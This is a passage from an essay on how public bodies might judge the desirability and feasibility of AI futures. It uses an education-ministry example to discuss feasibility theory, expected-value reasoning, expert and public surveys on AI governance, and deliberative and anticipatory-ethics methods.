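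Research funders could do something similar. If a funder publishes its reasons for supporting one classroom assistant and rejecting another, the next applicant can argue that her project resembles the one the funder supported. "Desirable" would gradually gain a more definite meaning in that funder's decisions.

The comparison is only partly reassuring. A judge usually decides about something that has already happened, with evidence from both sides, and the loser can often appeal. A ministry that judges a school system for 2036 has no past events to examine, and the pupils it will affect may not have been born. "Reasonable care" also sets a minimum, whereas the ministry has to choose between several futures that may all exceed it. Legal experience shows that people can work with a vague standard if they keep applying it to cases and giving reasons, but it provides less evidence that they can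 do so when the cases are decades away.

### Who gains from the remaining vagueness

Some vagueness will remain after these remedies. An official may not know whether learning deserves 52% of the weight or 58%, or how far children in other countries should count, and it would be dishonest to invent a figure. Vague aims can also be useful, because they let people start working together before they have settled everything. *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2004) notes that agreements on vague aims can provide stability and flexibility, but can also conceal widespread disagreement about particular cases.

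The concealment tends to favour whoever later decides what the word means. Suppose parliament approves a fund for "desirable AI in schools", with votes from supporters of both X and Y. A year later, the ministry's purchasing office writes a contract requiring software to teach thirty lessons a week. The country is now moving towards X, although parliament never voted for it, and the minister can truthfully say that she is carrying out parliament's wishes.

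Vague standards can also burden some people more than others. Nerlich worries that responsible innovation may become a box-ticking exercise for scientists who want funding, but also that it may become a powerful machine that alienates them. Both could happen under the same policy. A little-known researcher might spend weeks explaining why her project is desirable, while a company the minister admires wins approval with one paragraph about empowering learners.

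The people with the money and power to act should have to be the most precise. A parent at a public meeting may say only that something feels wrong, and officials should help her work out why. But a ministry that signs a ten-year contract should have to say what result would count against it, because otherwise parents cannot show that the contract was a mistake.

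## How much feasibility should count

Suppose the education ministry has worked out exactly what it means by "desirable" and concludes that Y, in which teachers work with AI assistants, is the best of its three scenarios. The country still cannot fill its teaching posts. Officials now have to decide how much this should count against Y, and they could follow any of three rules:

- *Screen first*: drop every future that people could not bring about, then choose the best of the rest.
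- *Rank first*: put the futures in order of desirability, then look for a route to the best one, moving down the list only if there is none.
- *Weigh both at once*: consider how good each future is and how much effort would change its chances, then put the effort where it does most good.

Screening out infeasible futures saves time, since nobody needs to debate a school system that would require more teachers than the country has adults. But if officials wrongly rule out a feasible future, they are unlikely to discover the mistake, because nobody looks for ways to achieve a future that has already been ruled out.

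Officials can avoid this problem by first ranking futures as if all of them were within reach and then considering what is feasible, as the philosopher Pablo Gilabert recommends. In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) points out that the full ranking is useful even when the best future is out of reach, because people can use it to choose among the others and to look for steps that could make the best one feasible later. However, a ranking is not enough to decide whether the ministry should spend this year's money on Y or on something more modest, because that decision requires weighing desirability and feasibility together.

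### Desirable, viable and achievable

In *Compass Points*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2006) applies three tests to any proposed alternative to capitalism. He asks whether it is desirable, whether it is viable, meaning it would keep producing the intended benefits once in place, and whether it is achievable from where people are now. The tests are nested, since not every desirable alternative is viable and not every viable one is achievable.

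Central planning is Wright's example of an alternative that was not viable. Socialists hoped that a rational plan would serve people better than the market, and several governments introduced one, but its unintended effects defeated its purpose. Viability can also depend on social conditions. Wright thinks an unconditional basic income might work in a country with a strong work ethic and sense of collective obligation, but not in a highly individualistic consumer society.

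Y could fail either of the last two tests. If the finance ministry cut a teaching post whenever AI assistants saved enough hours, pupils would never get the extra attention, and Y would not be viable. If the colleges could not train enough teachers, Y would not be achievable. The first problem might call for a law protecting teaching posts, and the second for more money.

Wright thinks people should study viable alternatives even when they cannot achieve them yet, because conditions may change and those who have done the work will be ready. He also argues that social limits, unlike the speed of light, depend partly on what people believe about them. A reform can fail simply because too few people think it could succeed.

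### What people could do if they tried

Wright accepts that viability and achievability are matters of degree. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith propose two tests of feasibility in *Political Feasibility*, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. Under the categorical test, a future is infeasible if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics. For example, the ministry cannot give every school more teachers than the average school has. The comparative test deals with soft constraints, such as economic, political and cultural conditions, which make success less likely without ruling it out. Under this test, one future is more feasible than another if people who tried to achieve it would be more likely to succeed. A teachers' union that opposes AI is a soft constraint on Y.

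That last condition separates feasibility from probability, because the ministry could retrain every teacher even if it doesn't intend to try. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, defines an outcome's degree of feasibility as its probability given the best action anyone could take to bring it about. In practice, people usually ask what is feasible for a particular person or body. Other people's unwillingness then counts as a soft constraint, but their own does not. Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave their country. Taking them in is much less feasible for Australia, because he would have to let them leave first.

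*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that this account misses obstacles that prevent people from trying. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood discusses a champion swimmer whose phobia of jellyfish is so severe that he cannot try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. He would succeed if he tried, but it seems odd to call the rescue feasible. A coalition government that would collapse before it could agree to attempt Y might be in a similar position. Gilabert deals with such cases by asking separately whether people can form and keep the intention, carry out the actions, and get the result they want.

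Another objection, from the philosopher David Wiens, is that money, technology and institutions have hard limits too. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that some of these limits are hard and others soft. The United States already has the resources for fairer and more efficient health care, but political culture and vested interests stand in the way, and people can change those. Still, Wiens is right that projects compete for resources. Hamlin adds that actions feasible separately may not be feasible together. The ministry might be able to retrain every teacher, or build study rooms in every district, but not both on one budget, so it should assess projects as a package.

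These accounts support a screen that removes only what nobody could do. Gilabert warns against a stricter screen that removes everything below a fixed probability. He imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack. Your chance is 1 in 52, but you clearly should draw a card.

### Why present odds are the wrong screen

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the present school system is worth 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Future A would be worth 9 and has a 10% chance of happening. Future B would be worth 5 and has a 60% chance. The education ministry can afford to promote only one of them. Any increase in that future's chance would reduce the chance that schools stay as they are and leave the other future's chance unchanged.

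Officials should multiply each improvement by the change in probability that the ministry's money would buy. An official who screened out every future with less than an even chance would drop A. A colleague who instead multiplied each improvement by its present chance would score A at 5 × 0.1, or 0.5, and B at 1 × 0.6, or 0.6, and would also choose B. Both methods credit the ministry with chances that exist whether or not it spends anything.

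| Use of the money | Improvement on the present | Chance now | Chance after spending | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote A, with a large effect | 5 | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Promote B | 1 | 60% | 80% | 0.2 |
| Promote A, with a small effect | 5 | 10% | 13% | 0.15 |

If the money would raise A's chance by 10 percentage points and B's by 20, A is the better choice, even though it remains much less likely than B. If the money would raise A's chance by only 3 points, B is the better choice. Officials do not need an exact estimate of the effect on A. They only have to judge whether it would be larger or smaller than 4 points, where the two options are equal.

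Present odds can still be evidence about that effect. If A has a 10% chance after twenty years of well-funded campaigns, another campaign is unlikely to double it. But if the chance is that low because nobody has ever proposed A to parliament, a modest effort might raise it a lot.

The attempt itself may also do harm. If promoting A disrupted lessons, and that harm came to 0.4 on the same scale, the net gain from promoting it would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and B would be better.

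### What European experts wanted and expected

A survey on AI governance shows how far judgements of desirability and probability can differ. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi, which surveys experts in several rounds to map their disagreements rather than force a consensus. They invited 203 experts in European AI policy, and 29 replied, including officials, academics and staff of NGOs and think tanks. Twenty-two people took part in the first round, in April and May 2024, and 19 in the second, in May and June. Twelve answered both.

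In the first round, the experts rated eight statements about the future from 1 to 5, once for desirability and once for probability. One statement was that by the end of the decade, treaties or international bodies would have established robust instruments of global AI governance. Of those who answered, 86% called this desirable or very desirable, but only 28% called it likely or very likely. The table gives the average ratings.

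| Statement, shortened | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU AI governance | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
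| Severe safety restrictions on larger AI models | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies away | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

Ojanen and colleagues overstate a real "desirability-probability gap" when they conclude that experts consider the policies they most want the least probable. The 28% is the share of experts who thought global governance likely, not the probability they gave it. On average, they rated its probability close to 3, the neutral point. They thought severe restrictions on large models were both less probable and less desirable than global governance. They also thought regulation was unlikely to drive companies away, an outcome few of them wanted.

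The evidence on citizen participation is mixed too. Several experts praised it in their comments, but it came last when the panel ranked five priorities for AI governance. Its ranks added up to 66, while the totals for the other four were between 59 and 64, with a lower total meaning a higher priority. Respondents also found the ranking questions difficult, and Ojanen and colleagues dropped such questions from the second round. When the experts chose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach, 45% included the lack of ways for citizens to take part. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility may have lowered participation's rank, which is possible, but such a small difference needs little explanation.

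About 22 people answered, so one different answer would move a result by almost five percentage points. Only three of the 29 experts came from industry, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have produced more faith in regulation. Researchers usually ask a Delphi panel to reconsider its first answers, but Ojanen and colleagues did not, so the figures for the gap come from a single round.

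The answers are also more than two years old. In 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying its digital rules, and in July 2026 an amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The same experts might now estimate the likelihood of strong enforcement quite differently.

### Realism or resignation

The gap may simply mean that the experts were realistic, since they knew how slowly international negotiations move. Or it may mean that they were resigned to failure in a way that makes it more likely.

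Resignation can be self-fulfilling even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose ten governments all want a treaty on AI, but each will send negotiators only if it expects at least six of the others to do so. If each expects only two others to come, nobody comes, and their pessimism appears justified. If each expects all the others to come, they all come. The two cases differ only in what the governments expect. This is what Wright means when he says that beliefs about limits affect what is possible.

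Ojanen and colleagues treat the preferred policies as both less probable and less feasible, but the expert ratings do not separate the two. The experts estimated how likely the policies were, and those estimates include guesses about whether governments would try. Measuring feasibility would require asking how likely a treaty would be if, say, the EU made it a top priority for five years. If the experts still thought it unlikely, that would support realism. A much higher estimate would suggest that the main obstacle was a lack of effort.

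Resignation explains low expectations for citizen participation more convincingly than low expectations for global governance. The EU could set up citizen panels largely on its own, so if experts think this unlikely, they are probably predicting that it will not try hard enough. A global treaty depends on the United States, China and others, and their unwillingness is a soft constraint on what the EU can do.

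Another mistake Southwood describes may also be involved: people sometimes reject a goal because one version of it is infeasible. For example, they may decide that a country cannot become carbon neutral when they mean that it cannot do so without higher petrol prices. The statement about global governance gave the United Nations as an example, and in the second round the panel rated UN cooperation well below standard-setting and international agreements as a forum for AI. Some respondents may therefore have doubted the example more than the goal.

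In the second round, 84% of the panel rated enforcement resources as important for keeping the AI Act useful as technology changed, the highest share for any of the six options. This was the panel's most practical advice because the EU can supply money and staff for enforcement, and a budget committee can do more with it than with a low estimate of the chances of global governance.

### The language of an AI race

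Ojanen and colleagues argue that talk of a race towards artificial general intelligence contributes to the gap. If the policies people most want could mean losing the race, politicians may stop treating them as real options. AI companies also often use this language to argue against regulation. The argument is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Researchers could test it by describing AI development as a race to half of a panel and neutrally to the other half, then comparing their estimates.

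If a rival country will go on building more powerful systems whatever Europe does, European officials have to take that into account, whether or not they call the competition a race. But the word "race" also suggests that there is a finishing line and that whoever crosses it first wins something decisive, an idea Ojanen and colleagues consider questionable. Officials who accept this idea uncritically may treat a rival's speed as fixed, when an agreement might change it.

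The word "race" can also lead people to assume that winning is desirable before anyone has discussed it. One academic on the panel wanted to "extract Europe from the AI race mentality" and ask first what European societies need. The panel as a whole seems to have had some sympathy with this view. On a scale from 1 to 5, it gave building public infrastructure for AI an average of 4.42, but growing large European AI companies only 2.79. One respondent doubted that a European competitor would serve citizens any better, because it would face the same pressures as American companies.

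A minister who says that other countries will not sign a treaty is making a claim about feasibility, which diplomats can check. If she says that Europe must not fall behind, she should also explain to the public what Europe would lose if it did.

### Wishful planning

The opposite mistake is to assume that a future is achievable because it is attractive. Wright, who wanted radical change, warns that hope and anger can mobilise people without giving them institutions that work. He thinks history is full of heroic victories over oppression that led to new forms of domination. In *Real Utopias as Destination, Process and Strategy*, he adds that the search for perfection can get in the way of practical improvements.

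Wishful planners may also overestimate themselves. Gilabert imagines Celeste, a talented party leader who could do more for social justice than her likely successor, Delia. But Celeste has been in power for a long time and has good reason to fear becoming corrupt. If she considers only what she could achieve at her best, she will stay. If she also considers what she is likely to do, she may decide to step down. This is consistent with the rule that one's own unwillingness does not make something infeasible, because Celeste's success is still feasible. But she should not risk the party's future on it if she expects to fail. She can also work to change the party's rules so that the next leader faces less temptation.

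The ministry could apply the same caution to Y by judging the whole path and not only its end. Suppose it has two plans. The first closes the training colleges and spends the money on AI tutors for homework, which produces a school system worth 6 but makes Y unreachable. The second expands the colleges, which produces a system worth only 5 but gives a 40% chance of eventually reaching Y, worth 9. If the second plan has no other risks and the years in between do not matter, its expected value is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6, so it is better than the first.

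Now suppose the expansion also has a 20% chance of ending in disaster because the reforms exhaust the teachers and many leave. If that outcome is worth 0, the chance of staying at 5 falls to 40% and the expected value of the second plan falls to 5.6, so the ministry should choose the first plan. In both cases, officials who looked only at the next step would have chosen the first plan, and officials who looked only at the destination would have chosen the second.

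## Whether the public and experts agree on desirable futures

The ministry could compare its plans for Y only because someone had already assigned a value to each school system. Parents and AI specialists might assign different values. If so, officials need to know whether the two groups disagree about the facts or want different things, because more evidence can resolve only a disagreement about facts.

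### Seventy-one short scenarios

The most detailed comparison comes from Germany. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. They wrote 71 scenarios that completed the sentence "In 10 years, AI..." with phrases such as "teaches students" or "destroys humanity". Each person saw a random 15 and used six-point scales to rate each one's likelihood, its risk to them personally, its usefulness, and how positive or negative they would find it if it came true.

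The wording of the last question lets someone call a development good while thinking it will never happen. The European Policy Delphi also separated desirability from probability, but only experts took part.

Brauner and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −100% to +100%, with 0 as the midpoint. These are the averages over all 71 scenarios:

| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
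| Likelihood | +25.2% | +12.7% |
| Risk | +19.3% | +34.7% |
| Benefit | +15.3% | −5.2% |
| Value | −4.0% | −19.7% |

Experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. Both groups gave the developments a negative value on average, but this average depends heavily on which ones were listed, and the list includes surveillance, crime and human extinction. The differences between the groups are more informative, especially on individual scenarios.

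| In ten years, AI... | Value to experts | Value to public |
|---|---|---|
| makes our society more sustainable | +66.7% | +8.3% |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +60.5% | +16.0% |
| decides on medical treatments | +38.5% | −15.1% |
| can optimise itself | +29.0% | −9.5% |
| teaches students | +22.2% | −12.4% |
| controls what and how we learn | −11.8% | −16.7% |
| makes political decisions | −29.3% | −50.2% |
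| supervises our private life | −66.7% | −50.6% |
| is misused by criminals | −92.1% | −66.1% |

Experts welcome both an AI that diagnoses an illness and one that chooses the treatment, but the public would accept only the diagnosis. Experts also like the idea of AI teaching students, while the public does not, which is awkward for the education ministry. But "teaches students" could describe two different things, so it would probably fail the tests of precision.

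Overall, the groups ranked the scenarios in a similar order, though they agreed more about which developments would be better than about which were likely. The correlation between their ratings was 0.855 for value and 0.734 for likelihood, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

A correlation does not measure how high the ratings are. If experts gave three projects +60, +40 and +20, and the public gave the same projects +20, 0 and −20, the correlation would be perfect. A ministry could use either group's ratings to decide which project to fund first, but the two groups would give opposite answers on whether to allow the third project at all.

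The figures for single scenarios are also imprecise, because each person rated only 15 of the 71. On average, a scenario had about 232 ratings from the public and 25 from experts. The five-point gap on AI that controls what we learn could easily be due to chance, but the gap of more than 38 points on AI that optimises itself is harder to explain that way.

The experts were not a random sample either. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 researchers through their own networks and recent publications, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 experts whose answers they used, 77 were from Germany, 93 were men, and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI. Their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Some of the gap between the experts and the public may therefore reflect differences in age and gender.

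### A disagreement about facts, or a first reaction

In an earlier analysis of the public's answers, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, found that perceived risk and benefit together account for 96.4% of the variation in value between topics. Expected likelihood had no significant relation to value. Their results amount to a simple formula for the public's average rating of a scenario, in percentage points:

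value ≈ 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

The public rated AI that can optimise itself at 43.0 for risk and 11.6 for benefit. The public's formula predicts a value of about −12, close to the actual −9.5. Experts rated the same scenario at 30.4 for risk and 58.0 for benefit. Putting their ratings into the public's formula gives a value of about +27, compared with their actual rating of +29.0. For AI that teaches students, the same calculation gives +28, compared with the experts' actual rating of +22.2.

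For these two scenarios, the groups seem to weigh risks and benefits similarly but expect different ones. That would help the ministry, because a trial could show parents or experts that they had misjudged how useful the tutors were.

Brauner and colleagues put more emphasis on a difference in how experts and the public weigh benefit and risk. When they compared people instead of topics, benefit counted about 3.2 times as much as risk for experts, but about twice as much for the public. But when they compared topics, risk had almost the same weight in both groups.

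A less encouraging explanation for the 96.4% is that people rated each scenario on a general impression. Someone who dislikes the sound of a scenario may call it risky, useless and negative without weighing risk against usefulness, and the three ratings will still fit together. Members of the public typically finished the survey in 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of the five ratings on 15 scenarios. Brauner and colleagues dropped one of the five, risk to society, because it matched personal risk so closely. People who were thinking carefully would probably have found more cases where AI threatened others but not themselves.

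The public rated "destroys humanity" at −43.4%, which is less negative than its ratings for AI making political decisions (−50.2%) or reducing our need for personal relationships (−48.6%). Hardly anyone would defend that order on reflection. Experts rated "destroys humanity" at −80.8%, so the public was less negative than the experts, although the paper's text states the reverse.

Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures emotional reactions more than careful thought. The ratings help predict where a proposal will meet suspicion, but they are weaker evidence of whether it is ethically desirable, partly because the researchers did not ask respondents about fairness. A respondent who thought AI hiring was useful to companies but unfair to applicants could record the unfairness only as a risk or in their overall rating.

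### Adding the price

People may also stop agreeing on a goal once they hear what they would have to give up for it. Fathom, an American non-profit that works on AI governance, designed a survey to test this. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online in January and February 2026.

Fathom's *AI Governance* describes three rounds of questions. Respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI. Fathom then restated principles with a possible drawback, such as accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies". Finally, respondents had to choose between principles that might conflict.

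| Type of question | Principle or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated | Child safety | 90% "very important" |
| No cost stated | Slowing artificial general intelligence until people understand the risks better | 83% in favour |
| Cost stated | Accountability, despite liability risks for companies | 87% important |
| Cost stated | Verification, even if it slows innovation | 86% important |
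| Forced choice | Meaningful and secure work, or leaving it to the market | 66% to 23% |
| Forced choice | Shared decisions about AI, or leaving them to companies | 53% to 35% |
| Forced choice | Public AI infrastructure, or private companies | 50% to 37% |
| Forced choice | International coordination, or full US control | 49% to 41% |

Fathom reports that support for trust and accountability barely changed when it told respondents the costs. That is probably true, but some respondents could have become less keen without changing the 86% and 87% totals, which include milder support. The 90% for child safety counts only people who chose "very important".

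The drawbacks of accountability stated in Fathom's poll were also fairly easy to accept, since liability falls on companies and few people can picture an innovation that arrives late. Americans might feel the drawback of international cooperation more directly. Axios reports that support for it fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control. Fathom could have tested accountability as strictly by asking whether people would pay ten dollars more a month for an AI assistant whose maker had to compensate the people it harmed.

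Only 34% of respondents supported cooperation that meant ceding control, yet 49% preferred coordination to full American control. The question format may explain the difference, since someone who dislikes both options can reject a single proposal but has to lean one way when made to choose between two. An official who wants to know how many Americans support international coordination therefore has to specify the alternative.

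Child safety is the most popular principle, but people who consider it very important can still disagree about which rule to adopt. Fathom found the public split between requiring companies to verify that a product is safe for children before launch and allowing a faster launch with monitoring afterwards.

People also agree on some goals that many of them don't consider very important. Only 40% called cheaper AI for schools and non-profits very important, and 43% said the same of community input into decisions about AI. Most of the others did not oppose these goals, but if a minister had to cut a popular programme to pay for them, fewer people would back the minister than the overall support suggests.

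The heaviest users of AI were the most willing to give up governance for speed. They split 52% to 46% on whether AI companies should have to contribute to public benefit. Like the German experts, they know the technology better than most people and worry less about it. Knowledge may reduce worry, but people who worry less may also be more likely to use AI every day or make a career of it.

### Volunteers and invited guests

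In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0*, a book about the future of AI, and invited readers of the Future of Life Institute's website to say which future they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 people, more than thirteen times as many as in the German public sample. Despite its size, the survey may reveal little about what the public wants, because it invited readers of a single website.

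The respondents to Tegmark's poll were all volunteers. They may have been unusually hopeful or unusually frightened, and we can't tell which from the size of the poll. For example, if 100,000 people in a country of a million wanted superintelligence, and 10% of them answered an online poll compared with 1% of everyone else, the poll would get 10,000 answers from enthusiasts and 9,000 from others. It would show majority support for something only 10% of the country wants, and collecting ten times as many answers would not correct the error. Tegmark's page also displayed earlier answers next to the invitation, so new respondents could see what others had chosen.

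The poll's second weakness was that its scenario descriptions included the inhabitants' opinions of their own society. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve scenarios. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people consider this a good thing. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate. A respondent who prefers the dictator to the zookeeper may only prefer contented people to miserable ones, and might answer differently if the scenario names and the inhabitants' opinions were removed.

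Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a national survey of 2,000 American adults, three-quarters of whom wanted strong regulation of AI development. The survey had less than a seventh as many participants as the institute's earlier study, but its stronger method makes it better evidence about the American public. However, support for regulation does not show which future people prefer.

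The 2026 workshop on open-source AI selected its participants differently, and its groups raised the same themes in their visions of the future. The organisers of *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* listed 88 people with experience in open-source AI or in fields such as human rights and sustainability. Participants' nominations added 12 names, and 75 people registered. More than half worked in universities. It isn't surprising that such a group agreed on social justice and democratic governance, and a group of military planners or venture capitalists might have agreed just as easily on security or growth.

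The organisers did not ask for consensus, and the groups' proposals began to conflict when they turned their visions into actions. One proposal was a "safe harbor" for developers of open systems, while another was to make developers liable for foreseeable harm. One group stated in its list that openness was compulsory and also that systems should be closed when necessary to protect marginalised communities.

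Because the participants had so much in common, their conflicts are more informative than their agreement. If they produced incompatible proposals within a day, a group that represented the whole country would probably do so too. However, the researchers identified most of the conflicts afterwards by comparing written proposals, so the participants might have resolved some of them with more time.

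### Whether deliberation changes the answers

Deliberative polls try to replace first reactions with considered ones. Organisers survey a representative sample, give participants briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, let them discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts, then repeat the survey. The best recent evidence on AI comes from a poll that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran with Meta in November 2025. It asked 319 Americans about AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees.

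Participants considered three ways of deciding what the glasses record, first for the present and then for a future ten years from now in which many people wear them.

| Proposal | When | Support, before and after | Opposition, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide by themselves | Now | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% |
| | In ten years | 21.8% → 16.2% | 60.0% → 71.2% |
| The glasses choose but ask permission | Now | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% |
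| | In ten years | 46.9% → 40.5% | 28.0% → 35.7% |
| The wearer decides | Now | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% |
| | In ten years | 74.1% → 82.6% | 8.4% → 5.2% |

Deliberation strengthened the majority's view, partly because undecided people formed an opinion. The share of people with no answer on the current use of glasses that decide by themselves fell from 13.3% to 3.9%. Opposition rose by 18 points, almost twice as much, so some people who had already answered must also have changed their views. Views on the compromise, in which the glasses ask permission, did not change significantly in either period.

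The participants also became more willing to accept rules. Support for having no rules on AI glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. Support for letting workplaces and schools decide how people use the glasses there rose from 62.7% to 80.4%, partly because participants expected students to cheat.

Moving the question ten years ahead made little difference to the answers, and this fits two explanations. People may value control over their glasses so strongly that they would want it in any future, or they may have imagined today's world with more glasses in it, which is roughly what Nordmann would expect.

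Discussion also made people somewhat more positive about AI. The share who thought it had positive effects on their lives rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. The same measure rose in all ten national samples in Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, the first of which is covered in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). The increases ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. Yet Americans in 2025 were less positive after deliberating than Americans in 2023 had been beforehand, at 49.8%. The decline among Americans over those two years was therefore larger than the increase from discussion.

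Because Meta has a commercial interest in people liking AI, a rise in every sample is a reason to look closely at the briefing materials. An advisory committee checked them, and participants also turned against glasses that record without being prompted, a result that promotional materials would be unlikely to produce. The changes in the table include the effects of anything else that influenced participants between the two surveys, so it is important to compare them with the changes in a control group that answered both surveys without deliberating.

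Deliberation can also lead people to set conditions for a technology instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. The same laboratory held a forum on AI agents that month with 503 people from the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as approving an action before the agent completes it. An answer such as "yes, if a teacher approves each pupil's plan" is more useful to a ministry than an average rating of −12.4%. But these forums dealt with rules for particular products, and discussion may not have the same effect on a choice between whole futures such as X, Y and Z.

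### When everyone agrees on a bad future

In the German and American studies, people agree most reliably on broad matters: the rough order of better and worse developments, the importance of protecting children, and accountability for harm. They disagree more when they have to choose a rule or give up something themselves. The ministry might still hope to find one future that nearly everyone prefers after hearing its drawbacks, and then treat the question of desirability as settled.

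Suppose that in one version of X, AI tutors teach most children faster and taxes fall, but the tutors cannot teach children with severe learning difficulties, who must study alone at home. After a month of discussion, 95% of parents and every expert on the panel prefer this future to Y, though few of them have a child who would have to stay at home. It could still be unjust, because the vote counts how many people gain and lose, but not how much each of them loses or whether anyone may fairly impose that loss on a child.

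Agreement can also rest on a shared mistake. If parents and experts believe that the tutors teach reading well because they all saw the same misleading demonstration, the number of people who agree adds little evidence. Agreement is better evidence when people reach it from different information and after a chance to hear objections.

Some of the people affected cannot take part. The German survey's respondents were aged 18 to 85, and a child who will start school in 2036 has not been born yet. Adults can try to speak for that child, but they may also agree unanimously to save themselves money at the child's expense.

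A democrat could reply that officials have no better way to discover what is good than to let people argue and then vote. This is often true, and a government needs a very strong reason to override a well-informed majority. Agreement after a fair discussion can give the ministry the authority to act and makes a policy more likely to last. But having the authority to choose X doesn't make X the better future, so the 5% who voted against it should be able to keep giving their reasons after the vote.

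## How public institutions could make and use these judgements

If the education ministry wants to judge X, Y and Z openly, it has to decide whom to ask, when to ask them, and what should happen if the minister dislikes the answer. Public bodies have often gathered experts and citizens to discuss a scenario, but have rarely bound themselves to act on the result.

### Scenarios that experts and citizens add to

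TechEthos, a research project that the European Union funded from 2021 to 2023, collected ethical judgements about technologies still being developed. It covered climate engineering, neurotechnologies (which read or influence the brain) and digital extended reality, such as virtual reality. The researchers wrote scenarios, then asked experts and then citizens to add what was missing.

Sahota (2023) describes how the researchers listed trends from earlier studies and picked out factors that were highly uncertain and likely to have a large impact. For each factor they crossed two uncertainties in a two-by-two grid, which gave about four possible developments. They grouped these into three contrasting scenarios for each family of technologies, and partner organisations checked the drafts.

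The education ministry could draw a two-by-two grid based on whether AI tutors teach well without a teacher and whether parents trust them. If both are true, the country may move towards X. If the tutors teach well but parents distrust them, teachers will probably keep their classrooms. The grid also includes a case officials might otherwise overlook, in which the tutors teach badly but parents trust them.

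Experts then discussed the ethical problems in each TechEthos scenario and suggested solutions. Citizens from several European countries did the same in science cafés and game-based workshops, and raised points the experts had neglected. On climate engineering, the experts focused on geopolitical and environmental instability, while citizens worried about human health, gave more weight to safety and reliability, and asked about liability. A ministry that consulted only AI specialists about X might forget to ask who pays when a tutor gives a child dangerous advice.

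*Evolution of advanced TechEthos scenarios* (Buchinger, Mehnert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the findings helped to shape ethical guidelines for each family of technologies. Equity, reliability and environmental sustainability were themes in all of the guidelines. Hardly anyone would oppose these, so by themselves they would not lead a sponsor to give up a favourite project. Sahota also reports no ranking of the scenarios, so a funder could use TechEthos to identify concerns but not to decide which future to prefer.

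### Matching the method to the technology

TechEthos started from anticipatory technology ethics, a method that the philosopher Philip Brey proposed in 2012. As Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *From speculation to reality*, explain, it examines three levels:

- *Technology*: a collection of related techniques, such as nuclear power.
- *Artefact*: something people build with them, such as a reactor or a bomb.
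- *Application*: a particular use of an artefact, in a particular setting.

For the ministry, the technology might be conversational software, which can state falsehoods confidently regardless of who sells it. The artefact might be a tutor that records children's voices. Its applications might include replacing teachers, as in X, and helping them with marking, as in Y. The ministry could therefore approve the tutor and still have to decide which school system to build.

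Brey recommends asking engineers about the technology, and using existing assessments, futures studies and expert surveys to describe artefacts and applications. Ethicists compare each description with a checklist of values to identify problems. They then judge how likely each problem is and where values conflict. In an optional last stage, they work out who is responsible for dealing with each problem.

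When Umbrello and colleagues tried to use the method in TechEthos, they found that it relied too heavily on experts, treated some foresight work as optional and did too little to account for how effects differ over time. It also concentrated on harms, which is the most serious gap for anyone judging desirability. Judged on harms alone, a useless but harmless tutor would rank above an excellent one with a small privacy risk. Their revised method includes benefits, a wider range of participants and stories from different cultures.

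The right method may also depend on how far a technology has developed, as de Jong (2025) proposes in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*. De Jong distinguishes outcomes-oriented ethics, which assesses a technology's consequences, from meaning-oriented ethics, which examines how people imagine the technology, what they assume and who shapes those ideas. The proposal uses the nine technology readiness levels that NASA devised and the European Commission adopted for its funding.

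| Readiness level | Stage | Suitable ethical work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic research and proof of concept | Mostly examining visions, assumptions and concepts |
| 4–6 | Testing and prototypes | Examining visions and starting to assess consequences |
| 7–9 | Demonstration and deployment | Mostly assessing consequences in detail |

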